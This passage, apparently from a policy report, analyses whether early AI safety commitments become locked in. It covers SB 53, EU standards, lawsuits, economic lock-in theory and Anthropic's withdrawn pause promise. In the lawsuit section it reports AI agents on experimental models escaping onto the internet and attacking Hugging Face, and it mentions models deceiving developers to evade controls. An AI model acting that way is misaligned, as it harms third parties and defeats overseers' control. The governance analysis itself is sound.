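This is partly true, but SB 53 isn't only what the companies wanted. It also requires companies to report serious incidents to the state and protects whistleblowers, neither of which was in the Seoul text. Elected legislators also held hearings on it. For frameworks, this counts against the claim's fourth premise, that practices become fixed before anyone with authority reviews them. But the legislators reviewed whether companies should have frameworks, and left each company to judge whether its own was any good.

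A law that refers to a technical standard raises a different problem, because governments may have little control over the organisation that writes the standard. The EU relies heavily on standards bodies for the details of its rules on high-risk AI systems. A company that follows an officially recognised European standard is presumed to meet the corresponding legal requirement. A future standard could also replace the code of practice for general-purpose models.

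Hennessy and Mügge's *European standardization in flux*, based on documents, observation and ten interviews, finds that the European Commission has more control over standards bodies than critics suppose. It can attach legal conditions to its requests, offer or withdraw money, and criticise a standards body in public. The EU admits that it has intervened in exceptional ways on AI, including by joining working-group discussions about fundamental rights. Hennessy and Mügge warn that such interference could damage the integrity and legitimacy of European standard-setting. Governments can therefore control standards bodies, but greater control weakens the case for having an independent body write the rules.

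### Commitments in court

A promise with no legal penalty can still matter in a lawsuit. In negligence cases, courts ask whether a company took reasonable care, often by looking at what similar companies do. Wildeford, drawing on *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance* by Matthew van der Merwe, Ketan Ramakrishnan and Markus Anderljung, explains that a voluntary practice can become the benchmark for reasonable care once it is endorsed by experts and common in the industry. If most developers test their models for help with biological weapons, one that skips the test will have trouble defending itself in court after an attack.

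Following common practice does not always protect a company from liability, however. In the *T.J. Hooper* case of 1932, an American appeals court held tugboat owners liable for barges lost in a storm because the tugs had no working radios to receive weather warnings, although few tug owners supplied them at the time. An AI developer could likewise be held liable even if it followed every industry norm.

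The first dispute over SB 53 concerned a company's own framework. In February 2026 a watchdog group accused OpenAI of violating the law when it released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model (Nolan, 2026). OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had said that the model was the first to reach the "high" category for cybersecurity risk in the company's framework (Fortune, 2026). The watchdog argued that OpenAI had not applied the safeguards its framework required at that level. OpenAI said it was confident that it had complied. It reportedly maintained that the safeguards were needed only for models that could also act autonomously for long periods, and conceded that the framework's wording was ambiguous. Although this was an accusation and not a lawsuit, it shows that under SB 53 an unclear sentence in a safety framework, which before 2026 was an embarrassment, can determine whether a company has broken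 the law.

The major lawsuits of 2026 rely on older laws. In November California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI under the state's unfair competition and public nuisance laws. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* concerns an incident that July, when hundreds of AI agents running on experimental OpenAI models reached the internet and attacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models, for about two and a half days. The complaint alleges that OpenAI had assured the public that it ran such tests under strict control and constant oversight. Johnson (2026) reports in *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree* that the suit also accuses the company of obstructing state investigations.

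SB 53's definitions may not fit this incident well. Developers mostly have to report incidents that involve deaths, injuries or catastrophic losses, and a hacked website would ordinarily not qualify. They also have to report a model that deceives them to get around controls in a way that shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe, even if no harm results. To rely on that category, Bonta would have had to prove both the deception and the greater risk, whereas unfair competition law covers misleading business practices in general. SB 53 also bans misleading statements about catastrophic risk, which might apply to OpenAI's assurances.

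Four non-profits sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division the same month, asking a court to stop them from developing more advanced models. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) uses the companies' own warnings against them, such as Dario Amodei's estimate of a 25% chance that AI's future will go "really, really badly". Claims Journal's *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (2026) adds that Florida has asked a judge to bar OpenAI from developing new models without outside oversight. Either request, if granted, would impose a limit far stricter than anything in SB 53.

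A statute can also help someone who has no right to sue under it. Tech Justice Law's *Michael Lines v. OpenAI Complaint* (2026), filed for a man who attempted suicide after weeks of conversations with ChatGPT, relies on a Californian rule known as negligence *per se*. A court presumes that a defendant was careless if four conditions hold:

1. The defendant violated a statute.
2. The violation caused the injury.
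3. The injury was of the kind that the statute was meant to prevent.
4. The victim belonged to the group that the statute was meant to protect.

The complaint applies this rule to medical licensing laws. A future plaintiff could try applying it to SB 53, but the third condition would be hard to meet unless the injury came from something like a catastrophe.

The same complaint also relies on the doctrine of negligent undertaking, under which anyone who volunteers for a safety task must perform it with reasonable care. It alleges that Altman personally took over safety work before GPT-4o's release and cut months of testing to days. If courts accept such arguments, a company that promises to test its models could be liable for testing them badly.

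Joint promises also carry antitrust risk. According to Law360's *AI Cos. Hit With Antitrust Suit Over Deal To 'Pace The Frontier'*, AI users from two states allege that Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceX and Google broke competition law by publicly agreeing to "pace the frontier" and slow their work down together. Companies could therefore be sued both for breaking a safety promise and for making it jointly. Even if they win, their lawyers will probably advise them to promise less or to make their promises separately.

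### Challenges to the new laws

Courts could also weaken the duties that legislatures create. SpaceXAI, formerly xAI, is challenging a different Californian law, AB 2013, which requires developers to publish summaries of their training data. The company argues that the law violates the First Amendment by compelling speech and forces it to reveal trade secrets. S.T.O.P.'s *xAI LLC v. Bonta* (2026) reports that a district court refused to suspend the law and that the case is before a federal appeals court. Transformer's *The lawsuit that could kill all AI transparency laws* explains that a broad ruling for the company could threaten other transparency laws. SB 53's duty to publish a framework would be an obvious target.

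Congress could override the state laws. Skadden's *Landmark California AI Safety Legislation May Serve as a Model* (2025) notes that SB 53 followed a failed attempt in Congress to impose a moratorium on state AI laws. Supporters tried again in September 2025, when the American Artificial Intelligence Leadership and Uniformity Act was introduced in the House of Representatives. It would temporarily suspend most state AI laws.

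A Senate bill from the same month takes the opposite approach. The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, from the Republican Josh Hawley and the Democrat Richard Blumenthal, would require developers to submit their most advanced models to a federal testing programme before release. It uses the same threshold of 10²⁶ operations to define those models. Congress had passed neither bill by early December 2026, and both will lapse when the current Congress ends in January 2027.

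ARI wrote its paper because some people had proposed SB 53 as the national standard. If Congress adopted SB 53 and barred the states from going further, companies would have one set of duties instead of several. But California and New York could no longer try different rules, and correcting a mistake such as a badly chosen compute threshold might require another act of Congress.

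## What lock-in means and how to test for it

A compute threshold in federal law would be durable, but durability alone would not establish the third premise, which is that defaults become so hard to change that they persist even when better options exist. Testing this premise requires distinguishing defaults that survive because they are hard to change from those that survive because people are still content with them.

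The political theorist Langdon Winner wrote in 1980 that choices become fixed in equipment, investment and habit, so that "the original flexibility vanishes for all practical purposes" after the first commitments. *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (2026) applies this passage to early congressional hearings on AI. This strong version of the premise is hard to refute as it stands, because a default that survives seems to confirm it, and anyone can explain away a default that changes by saying that it had not become fixed yet.

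Two terms from economics help make the claim more exact. *Path dependence* means that earlier choices, including accidental ones, shape which later choices are available or attractive. *Lock-in* is narrower. A choice is locked in if it persists, even when a better option exists, because changing it costs too much or needs too many parties to move together. *Expert Assessment* (2025), a study of AI's environmental risks, defines lock-in more strictly, as putting the alternatives effectively out of reach. Hardly anything would meet that definition, since people can abandon almost any technology if they are willing to pay enough.

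### How an early lead becomes permanent

Arthur (1983), in *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events*, showed that lock-in can arise even when everyone chooses sensibly. His model became famous through a version he published in 1989. In it, two new technologies, A and B, compete to replace an old one. People arrive one at a time in random order, and each takes whichever is worth more to them at that moment and keeps it.

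Suppose that half of these people value A at 10 and B at 7, and the other half value B at 10 and A at 7. Each earlier adopter of a technology adds 0.5 to its value for everyone who comes later, perhaps because there are more people to exchange files with. For a person who prefers B, the values are:

value of A = 7 + 0.5 × (number of earlier A adopters)

value of B = 10 + 0.5 × (number of earlier B adopters)

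A starts 3 points behind for this person, and each adopter in its lead makes up 0.5, so A becomes the better choice once it leads by more than 3 ÷ 0.5 = 6 adopters. For example, if 20 people have chosen A and 13 have chosen B, A is worth 17 and B is worth 16.5. People who prefer A would choose it anyway, so once its lead passes 6, everyone picks A and the lead grows with every arrival.

Until that happens, each arrival is equally likely to raise or lower the lead by one. On average it takes 49 arrivals for one side to get seven ahead. Each technology has an even chance of winning, and nothing about A or B determines which one does.

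The result depends heavily on how much each adopter adds. If each added 0.1, the lead would have to exceed 30, which would take 961 arrivals on average. If each added nothing, no lead would be large enough, and the two technologies would split the market about evenly.

Many AI defaults become almost no more useful to each user as others adopt them. A student in Jakarta gains nothing when a student in San Francisco gets the same filter on her chatbot. But a newspaper that can read a file format benefits whenever another image generator starts writing it. Shared lists such as the MLCommons hazard categories fall in between, since results are easier to compare when more developers use the same list. Arthur's mechanism therefore gives good reason to worry about lock-in of formats, but little reason to worry about filters.

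Mild policies can fail in this model because a small subsidy may not offset the leader's advantage. Suppose A leads by 40 adopters. A newcomer who prefers B would still be 17 points worse off choosing B than A, and one who prefers A would be 23 points worse off. A 2-point subsidy for B would therefore change nobody's choice, but a 24-point subsidy would lead every newcomer to choose B. Arthur warned that if governments tried to keep two such technologies in balance, small subsidies would do nothing and large ones would drive the leader out.

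Arthur's model makes some strong assumptions, including that nobody owns or promotes either technology, nobody can delay choosing, and nobody considers what later adopters will do. It also assumes that each extra adopter keeps increasing a technology's benefits without limit. Arthur noted that if those benefits level off, both technologies may survive. *The Human-AI Delegation-Verification Dilemma* (2026) adapts his equation to people's reliance on AI and adds an opposing effect. As people delegate more work to AI, they check it less and miss more errors, so the quality of the results falls. Whether wider use still encourages more use depends on which effect is larger.

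In the example above, a win for either A or B would hurt half the adopters by the same amount, so neither outcome is a mistake. *Path Dependence*, Puffert's survey of the field, reproduces a variant by Arthur in which the market settles on the option that is worse in the long run. A is worth 10 points to the first adopter and gains 1 point for every ten adopters. B is worth only 4 at first but gains 3 points for every ten. The first person chooses A, and so does everyone after. The person who arrives after 90 others gets 19 points from A, but would have got 31 from B if those 90 had chosen it.

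### The typewriter keyboard

*Clio and the Economics of QWERTY* (David, 1985) gives the standard historical example of lock-in. Christopher Sholes spent six years rearranging the keys of his typewriter so that its typebars would jam less often, and mechanics at Remington nearly completed the QWERTY layout in 1873. By the start of the 1880s there were probably no more than about 5,000 QWERTY machines in the United States. Competitors were building typewriters with no typebars to jam, and one rival layout, the "Ideal", had a home row of ten letters that could spell over 70% of English words. Yet by the mid-1890s the industry was settling on QWERTY.

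David's explanation is touch typing, which appeared in the late 1880s and was first taught on Remington's layout. Three factors then combined. Typists' skills had to match the machines in offices, which David calls technical interrelatedness. Both the skills and the machines became more useful as QWERTY spread, which is the effect in Arthur's model. Typists who had learned one layout could not cheaply learn another, so their training was a nearly irreversible investment.

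Manufacturers could change a keyboard cheaply, but retraining typists was expensive, so they adapted their machines to the typists. The same reasoning applies to any system whose parts have to match, such as a picture format that both cameras and a social network's software must support.

David believed the world had ended up with a much worse keyboard than the rival layout August Dvorak patented in 1932. He cited US Navy experiments in which the gains from retraining typists on Dvorak's layout repaid the cost within ten days. He concluded that competition had pushed the industry to settle too early on "the wrong system".

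Liebowitz and Margolis disputed this evidence in *The Fable of the Keys* (1990). According to Puffert, they showed that the experiments behind the large claims for Dvorak were dubious, and they cited ergonomic studies that found an advantage of 2–6%. With a gain that small, retraining isn't worth the time. Someone who types for three hours a day and becomes 4% faster saves about seven minutes a day. If retraining takes 100 hours, they need more than three years of working days to recover that time.

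Puffert, who thinks path dependence is important, accepts that switching keyboards would cost more than it gained. But he points out that Liebowitz and Margolis never addressed David's account of how typing lessons gave QWERTY its lead. He also cites an estimate by the ergonomics expert Donald Norman that QWERTY is about 10% less efficient than the alternatives. The keyboard is therefore fairly good evidence that history can determine which standard wins, but weak evidence that people are stuck with one they should replace.

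### Persistence and remediable mistakes

Liebowitz and Margolis later turned this distinction into a general scheme. Liebowitz and Margolis, in *Path Dependence, Lock-In, and History*, separate three degrees of path dependence:

- In the first degree, an early choice persists and does no harm. Their example is a person who once parted their hair on the left and has done so ever since.
- In the second degree, the choice turns out worse than an alternative, but nobody could have known this at the time. People may regret it, but changing now would cost more than it would gain.
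- In the third degree, the mistake is *remediable*. Somebody knows, or knew, of a better option that was feasible and worth its cost, and people still failed to adopt it.

Liebowitz and Margolis accept that harmless persistence and unforeseeable mistakes are common, but they doubt that remediable mistakes last, because somebody can usually make money by correcting them. In Arthur's variant, for example, a company that owned B could sell it below cost to the first customers and raise the price once B had become valuable. In *Typing Errors* (*Reason*, 1996), they complain that the theory starts from the unremarkable fact that some things are durable and adds the much more dramatic claim that people are stuck with choices that no longer suit them.

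Their own main case is the contest between two home video formats. Sony's Betamax had the American market almost to itself for nearly two years before RCA began selling VHS machines in the summer of 1977. Within months VHS was outselling it. Recorders had strong network effects, since people swapped tapes and later rented films, but Betamax's lead didn't protect it. Buyers wanted to record whole films and football games, and the larger VHS cassettes ran for longer.

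Liebowitz and Margolis found that Betamax and VHS were technically almost the same apart from tape threading and cassette size, although many people remember Betamax as the superior format that lost. Anyone who says that an AI default has locked out a better option has to show that the option is better for the people who would use it.

Whether a mistake is unforeseeable or remediable can depend on the cost of switching. Suppose that twenty companies read and write the same format for marking AI images, and somebody invents a better one. The new format would be worth $5 million to each company if all of them used it, and nothing to a company that used it alone. Replacing the software costs each company $2 million. If they all switch, they gain $60 million in total, but a company that switches alone loses $2 million. If they all keep the old format to avoid that loss, the mistake is remediable.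 If the replacement cost $8 million each, the mistake would be an unforeseeable one, because keeping the old format would be the best choice available, however much everyone regretted it.

Liebowitz and Margolis would also count the cost of getting twenty companies to agree, like any other cost. If it came to more than $60 million, they would not consider the old format a mistake worth correcting. This reasoning is consistent, but it makes remediable mistakes very hard to find, because a failure to agree counts as evidence that agreement was expensive.

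The argument leaves out that the costs blocking a change can be real and still come largely from rules that a government can alter, as they did with Britain's coal wagons. British railways were still using small, antiquated wagons in the 1940s, although research that Puffert cites found that modern ones would have cut the railways' operating costs by about 56% and earned society a return of about 24%. Collieries and other firms owned many of the wagons, and regulation obliged the railways either to haul them at set rates or to compensate the owners. The railways would also have saved little until they had replaced a large share of the wagons. After the Second World War the government nationalised both the railways and the mines, and the problem soon disappeared.

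As worded, the third premise covers unforeseeable mistakes as well as remediable ones. Unforeseeable mistakes are probably the greater danger with AI commitments, since officials and companies wrote them when they knew little about how the technology would develop. They could not have avoided all such mistakes, but they had some control over how much a later correction would cost. (The conflict between acting early and knowing enough is the Collingridge dilemma, a subject for the discussion of adaptive governance.)

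A default is locked in if the people who could change it know of a better option but keep the default because of the money or effort needed to switch, including the effort of getting others to switch. The premise is false for a default if its owner replaces it in a routine product update, or if people keep it because they have found nothing better.

### Customers who can't easily leave

Lock-in can also tie a customer to one supplier. A *switching cost* is what a user, company or government must spend or give up to move from one system to another. Switching costs seem low for people who only chat with AI models. *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026) surveyed 170 active users of AI assistants and found that 82% used at least two, although the sample leaned towards people who are comfortable with technology. *Demand for LLMs* (Fradkin, 2025) studied OpenRouter, a marketplace that gives developers access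 to many models, and found that apps commonly used several at once and that demand for a new model settled within weeks. Developers who use such a marketplace are probably more willing than most to switch.

Moving a long conversation to another company has a measurable cost, because the old provider has stored its processing of the earlier text and the new one has to process it all again. In *Measuring and Charging for Retained Context in Long-Context LLM Services*, Lu, Lin and colleagues (2026) ran a small model on a laptop's graphics chip with a history of about 65,000 tokens. The model took 0.2 seconds to answer with the stored work and 48 seconds without it, and the answer without it cost 237 times as much. According to Taboga (2026), in *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1*, GPT-5.6 Sol cost $5 per million input tokens in July 2026. At that price, sending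 the same history to a new provider has a one-time cost of only about 33 cents.

Companies that have built their operations around one provider face larger switching costs. *Token Economics for LLM Agents* (2026) notes that providers use different formats for calling outside tools, and that stored memories and databases are expensive to export. A shared protocol for connecting models to tools has removed some of the cost. Taboga counts switching costs among the advantages that protect large American developers even when competitors release comparable models for anyone to download. Yet he reports that use of Chinese and downloadable models rose sharply in the eighteen months after DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025, so these advantages did not stop customers from trying alternatives.

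Burnat and Davidson (2026), in *Scaling, Lock-In, and Proxy Compliance*, connect switching costs to safety. Their mathematical model has a vendor that sells an AI system, a customer that uses it and a regulator that can punish the vendor only when there is evidence of harm. The vendor first chooses its *auditability*, meaning how easily others can examine the system, and its *mitigation*, meaning how much it does to prevent harm. The customer then decides how much *monitoring* to do. In the worked example, the system would cause harm with a probability of 0.6 if the vendor did nothing, and mitigation reduces this directly:

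probability of harm = 0.6 − mitigation

The vendor's expected penalty is proportional to:

probability of harm × (chance that evidence emerges + strength of independent audits)

The effect of lock-in passes through four steps.

1. The vendor makes its system just auditable enough to satisfy the customer's purchasing rules. Going further would cost money and expose it to more penalties.
2. The customer becomes dependent on the system. Evidence of harm is useful to a customer that can demand compensation or threaten to leave, but a switching cost of *s* divides this leverage by 1 + *s*. At *s* = 9, the customer has a tenth of the leverage it would have if leaving were free.
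3. Because the customer can do less with any evidence it finds, it spends less on monitoring.
4. Less monitoring produces less evidence, so the vendor expects smaller penalties and spends less on mitigation.

Burnat and Davidson solve the example for three situations. Portability here means the customer can take its data and tools elsewhere fairly cheaply, which lowers *s* from 9 to 1.

| Situation | Switching cost | Independent audit | Monitoring | Mitigation | Expected harm |
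|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High lock-in, no audit | 9 | 0 | 0.03 | 0.23 | 0.37 |
| Portability alone | 1 | 0 | 0.10 | 0.33 | 0.27 |
| Portability and independent audit | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.60 | 0 |

Monitoring drops to zero in the last row because there is no harm left to look for.

Portability reduces expected harm by about 27%. Removing switching costs altogether would not reduce it much further, since the same equations with *s* = 0 give an expected harm of about 0.21. The audit has a larger effect. Burnat and Davidson calculate that an audit strength of about 0.42 eliminates the harm in this example however high the switching cost is, so the zero in the last row doesn't depend on portability. They call lock-in an amplifier of weak safeguards, which can persist without lock-in if outsiders have no independent way to detect harm. They also warn that an audit can become a ceremony that protects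 nobody. Such an audit would add little to the audit term in the equation.

All of this is theory, and Burnat and Davidson chose the numbers to illustrate the mechanism rather than estimating them from data. The model has one vendor and a single round of decisions, so the vendor can't lose customers to a safer competitor or gain a bad reputation over time. Burnat and Davidson suggest tests of the model, such as checking whether customers with deeper integrations monitor less, but have not run them.

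The model also concerns a different kind of persistence from the one in the third premise. It predicts that a vendor's safeguards will stay weak while its paperwork stays in order (proxy compliance), not that an installed safeguard becomes impossible to replace. It is still relevant to the spread of defaults, because a firm in Bangkok that depends on an American vendor's filter and can't easily switch has less reason to find out how much the filter misses in Thai.

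### Five tests

The historical cases suggest five questions to ask about any default. None of them requires waiting decades to see whether it survives.

1. **How many parties must change together?** One company can compare costs and benefits and decide. The British railways could not save much until many separate wagon owners had changed too.
2. **How long does replacement take?** Equipment that lasts for decades slows any change, but durability alone only delays it until the equipment wears out. Railway gauges have outlived every piece of the original equipment because tracks and wheels wear out at different times, and each replacement has to fit what remains.
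3. **Do old files or devices stop working?** If they do, the change imposes costs on people who may gain nothing from it, as a new keyboard would have done to trained typists.
4. **Does a law name the choice?** Jedlička gives the example of Britain's Gauge Act of 1846, by which Parliament settled a commercial fight over the width of railway tracks. After such a law, engineers who want a change must first persuade legislators.
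5. **Can a rival run alongside?** Arthur's adopters had to pick one technology. The Apple IIc computer of the 1980s had a switch that changed its keyboard from QWERTY to Dvorak, so one person could adopt the new layout without waiting for anyone else. Farmers who control pests with predatory insects have no such freedom if pesticide drifts over from their neighbours' fields.

How many parties must act and whether a rival can run alongside the existing default probably matter most. If one party can act alone, or if people can use the new option while keeping the old one, the other obstacles mostly delay the change.

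The table applies these questions to five AI defaults. The entries are judgements based on how each default works, since nobody has measured them systematically.

| Default | Who must move together | Time to replace | Old files and devices | Named in law | Rival alongside | Risk of lock-in |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text of a safety framework | One company | Days to months | Unaffected | The document is required, but the company writes most of it | Yes | Low |
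| Filter on a company's servers | One company | Days to months | Apps keep working, but some answers change | Usually not | Yes | Low |
| Behaviour trained into a released model | Nobody, since each user decides alone | Old copies can last indefinitely | Keep working | Usually not | Yes | Low, but the maker can't recall copies |
| Signed file format | AI companies, camera makers, platforms and newsrooms | Years | Old marks become unreadable if software drops the format | Described closely but not named | Yes, at extra cost | Highest of the five |
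| Compute threshold in a statute | A majority of legislators, usually with a governor or president | Months to years | Unaffected | Yes | Not within the same law | Moderate |

A framework's text is easy to replace because nothing technical depends on the wording. Anthropic already keeps a voluntary framework next to the one it wrote for legal compliance. Its legal duty to have a framework is much harder to remove than any sentence in it. (How often companies have in fact weakened their frameworks is a matter for the next section.)

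A filter on a company's own servers is similar. The company can try a new filter on a small share of requests and compare the results before switching everyone over. Customers who have adjusted their products to how the old filter behaves may complain, but they can't prevent the change. If a bad filter stays in place for years, it's probably because the company sees no reason to improve it, which is closer to Burnat and Davidson's problem than to Arthur's.

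A decision can be irreversible without locking anyone in. Once a model is released, its maker can't undo the release, but each user can retrain the model or move to another without asking anyone. *When Is the Same Model Not the Same Service?* (Li, He and colleagues, 2026) studied requests to hosted open models in late 2025 and found that older versions stayed in use after newer ones came out. This persistence may not be lock-in, because the users may simply have been satisfied with what they had.

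Trained behaviour might also outlast the model. Jedlička uses the term "foundational imprints" for early technical and governance choices that leave lasting traces in later models. A developer who trains a new model on an old model's answers could copy its refusals unintentionally. This would be lock-in only if developers noticed the inherited behaviour, wanted to remove it and found the cost too high. Until they notice it, better testing would help more than coordination.

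The signed file format is the best candidate because it has all three features that David found in the typewriter trade. Generators and readers have to match, each new participant makes the format more useful to the others, and cameras and archives last for years. Suppose a clearly better format appears in 2030 and every new camera uses it from then on. If photographers keep a camera for eight years on average and replace them at a steady rate, only three-eighths of the cameras in use will write the new format by 2033, unless manufacturers can update the old ones. Platforms would have to read both formats throughout the change, and newsrooms would need the old software for as long as they kept old pictures.

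The marking rules would do little to help the new format at first, because California's platform duties cover only widely adopted formats and the European code calls for proof that an alternative works equally well.

Even so, the obstacles are lower than they were for railways. A train can't easily run on two gauges, but a generator could attach both an old record and a new one to the same picture. This would take some engineering work and make the file slightly larger, but early adopters would lose no readers, which would remove most of the penalty for moving first. One organisation also controls some parts of the system. C2PA has already replaced its interim trust list without needing a new file format.

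A statutory compute threshold is the opposite case, because changing it is technically trivial but politically awkward. No software stops working if California changes 10²⁶ to some other number. But the legislature has to find time for a vote, and developers that a lower threshold would newly cover have a reason to oppose it. Other jurisdictions can set different thresholds, as the EU does, but this does not help Californians if their own is wrong. A threshold may outlive its usefulness mainly because few people care enough to change it. That counts as lock-in under the definition above only if legislators know of a better measure and find the change too difficult to make.

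The third premise is therefore most plausible for shared formats, less plausible for numbers in statutes, and least plausible for the texts and filters that one company controls. Even for formats, it is still a prediction. There would be evidence for it if, for several years, the main AI companies and platforms agreed that another format was better and could afford to adopt it, but kept using the old one because none of them would move first.

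## Commitments that were withdrawn or weakened

If a company drops a commitment with little trouble, that is evidence against the third premise, at least for similar commitments. It also supports the rival claim that companies abandon promises too easily. The best-documented case is Anthropic's rewrite of its safety framework in February 2026. The company published the new text with its reasons for the change, and the employee who led the rewrite defended it at length to people who felt betrayed.

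### Anthropic's promise to pause

In its first framework, from September 2023, Anthropic wrote that its scheme "implies that we commit to pause the scaling" of its models, or to hold back their release, if it could not comply with its own safety procedures. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz quotes this passage in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026), an essay critical of the rewritten framework.

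The promise always had an exception, and Williams and Freund describe how it grew. In 2023 it covered only an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless rival about to cause a global catastrophe. From October 2024, Anthropic could also lower its safeguards if another developer passed, or was about to pass, one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent protections. Anthropic would then have to acknowledge the overall risk and press the US government to regulate.

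The third version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* took effect on 24 February 2026 without the general promise to pause. It lists measures that Anthropic plans to take whatever its rivals do, and a more demanding set for the whole industry, which the company says it "cannot commit to following" alone. The policy's strongest security measures are now only on the industry list. They correspond roughly to Security Level 4, a standard from the research organisation RAND for protecting model weights against state-backed thieves.

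In two cases, Anthropic still promises to delay "highly capable" models, which it defines as those that could compress two years of AI progress into one. The first is when it has a clear lead over its competitors and can't yet make a strong argument that the risk is contained. The second is when it has strong evidence that all competitors with such models have contained the risk and its own measures fall short of theirs.

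Williams and Freund point out that this reverses the starting point. Anthropic used to start with strong safeguards, which it could lower if rivals did not match them. Now it starts with weaker ones and will strengthen them if rivals do the same or if it has a clear lead. This matters most when Anthropic can't tell what its rivals are doing, which it expects to happen often. In those cases, the stronger requirements would have applied under the old wording but no longer do.

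### The company's reasons

Anthropic mainly argues that the danger depends on what every leading developer does. If a careful company paused while others carried on, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the careful company could no longer do safety research on the best models. Anthropic acknowledges that this situation had not yet arisen, and it dropped the promise before ever having to stop because of it.

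Anthropic also blamed its ambiguous thresholds. Nine months after switching on its safeguards against biological weapons as a precaution, it still couldn't show that the risk was high, despite supporting a long laboratory trial. It says more powerful models are available before such studies finish. A pause based on such evidence would probably not have persuaded other companies or governments to act.

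The third reason was that government policy had shifted towards competitiveness and economic growth. Anthropic had hoped that governments would help with the most expensive safeguards by the time it needed them. RAND describes its highest security level, one above the level on the industry list, as "currently not possible" and likely to need help from national security agencies.

Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, gives another reason for it in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a post setting out his personal views. Under the old policy, declaring that a model had crossed one of the higher thresholds could have forced a pause, so staff were under enormous pressure to conclude that it had not. He doesn't think the company made any unreasonable decisions, but he felt the pressure himself.

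On 10 February 2026, Anthropic announced that its model Claude Opus 4.6 had not reached a threshold for automating AI research, but conceded that it was becoming hard to be confident of this. Crossing the threshold would have obliged the company to make a full case that it had dealt with the risk of misaligned models. Two weeks later, Anthropic's new framework dropped that threshold and kept only a higher one. The company may have removed a threshold it was about to cross, learned that the threshold was in the wrong place, or both.

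### Whether Anthropic broke its word

Karnofsky defends the change on the grounds that Anthropic had always reserved the right to revise the policy. He helped develop the idea of such frameworks in 2023 and says that a voluntary pause was never one of their main goals. He doubts that any leading company would slow down significantly on its own because of such a framework. But he accepts that the policy seemed to be a binding promise and that Anthropic was responsible for that impression.

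Oliver Habryka, who runs the discussion forum LessWrong, replied to Karnofsky's post that Anthropic employees had told him more than a dozen times that the policy did bind the company. Mowshowitz's essay includes an earlier exchange in which Evan Hubinger, an Anthropic researcher, rebuked someone for doubting that the conditions for a pause were clear. Hubinger answered in 2026 that he had meant only that the policy stated the conditions clearly, and that Anthropic could still change them. Another commenter said people had made career decisions because of the promise. Karnofsky thought there was probably some truth in this, but said he had seen few specifics about who had promised what to whom.

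Some critics don't want the old policy back. Habryka thinks it was unworkable and that Anthropic was right to abandon it. Mowshowitz thanks the company for announcing the change before it had to break the promise in practice. The critics object that Anthropic benefited from people's trust in the promise and should be held accountable for breaking it. Breaking a voluntary commitment carries no legal penalty. Loss of trust is one of the few penalties available, so the critics' public complaints were about as much enforcement as anyone could provide.

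Williams and Freund disliked the rewrite at first, mainly because it made Anthropic more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks, but they came to see it more favourably. They reasoned that Anthropic could have paused and fallen behind, used the exception while arguing that its own contribution to the risk was small, or dropped the promise openly. They preferred the third option because they had already thought a pause unlikely. They also valued the new public risk reports, although these still depend largely on what the company chooses to disclose.

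One of their two main reservations was that Anthropic could have made more promises that did not depend on what rivals did, such as a minimum number of staff for its safety goals. They also feared that other companies would use the rewrite as an excuse to weaken their own commitments without publishing anything extra in return.

They reasonably prefer honesty, but in doing so they concede much of the rival claim. If nobody expected Anthropic to keep the promise once it became expensive, the promise was weak before the company withdrew it.

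### What stayed in place

Anthropic withdrew a promise about future safeguards but kept the safeguards already in place. Under the new framework, it commits to "maintain or improve" its ASL-3 protections, including classifiers at least as robust as the originals, whatever its rivals do. This wording is firmer than before, because an earlier exception would have let Anthropic lower these protections if competitors had none.

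The burden of carrying out these commitments probably explains much of why they were withdrawn or weakened. Anthropic says that it could put the ASL-3 safeguards in place on its own at a reasonable cost, but that the higher levels might have required it to stop work for years.

Habit and organisation probably helped too. Karnofsky says many parts of the company became involved in the classifiers. Engineers had to build them into the systems that serve customers, while other staff handled complaints about blocked requests, ruled on exemptions, and made sure that partner companies offering the models ran the same filters. When someone suggests loosening a safeguard, colleagues often point out that the company would have to explain the change in its next safeguards report. Karnofsky is unsure whether this protection was worth the effort.

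This is a mild form of hardening that falls short of lock-in. Anthropic could replace the classifiers without asking anyone outside the company, and there is no sign that it knows of a better option it can't adopt. The simplest explanation for why the classifiers stayed is that the company still wants them.

Anthropic has relaxed some of the rules for safeguards already in use. In May 2025, the month it activated ASL-3, it amended a footnote so that the security standard no longer covered sophisticated insiders, such as a skilled employee trying to steal the model weights. The footnote had previously excluded only highly sophisticated insiders working for a state.

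In an earlier change, in 2024, Anthropic extended the interval between tests from three months to six after finding that it had completed one round three days late. The company said that this would avoid rushed, lower-quality tests. That reason is sensible, but the change also made the commitment much easier to keep.

### Google and OpenAI

Google's pledge on weapons was older and simpler. EPIC's *Google Rolls Back Responsible AI Principles* (2025) traces it to the 2018 outcry over Project Maven, a US Department of Defense contract to analyse drone footage with AI. Google decided not to renew the contract and, days later, published principles ruling out weapons "whose principal purpose or implementation" was to injure people, as quoted by SecurityWeek. They also ruled out surveillance that violated internationally accepted norms. CBS News' *Google Pledges Not to Use AI for Weapons or Surveillance*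 noted at the time that Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, had not specified how the company would be held accountable.

Google removed these exclusions on 4 February 2025. It promised instead to stay consistent with "widely accepted principles of international law and human rights" and to assess whether the benefits of its work substantially outweighed the risks. In its announcement, *Responsible AI*, Google cited a global competition for leadership in AI and argued that democracies should lead and that companies and governments should work together to support national security. The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights (2025) called the new reference to human rights "almost meaningless".

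A promise not to build something creates no technical component, so when Google dropped the pledge, it had no filter to remove or file format to replace, and no customer's software stopped working. The pledge had lasted nearly seven years, but only because Google kept choosing to honour it.

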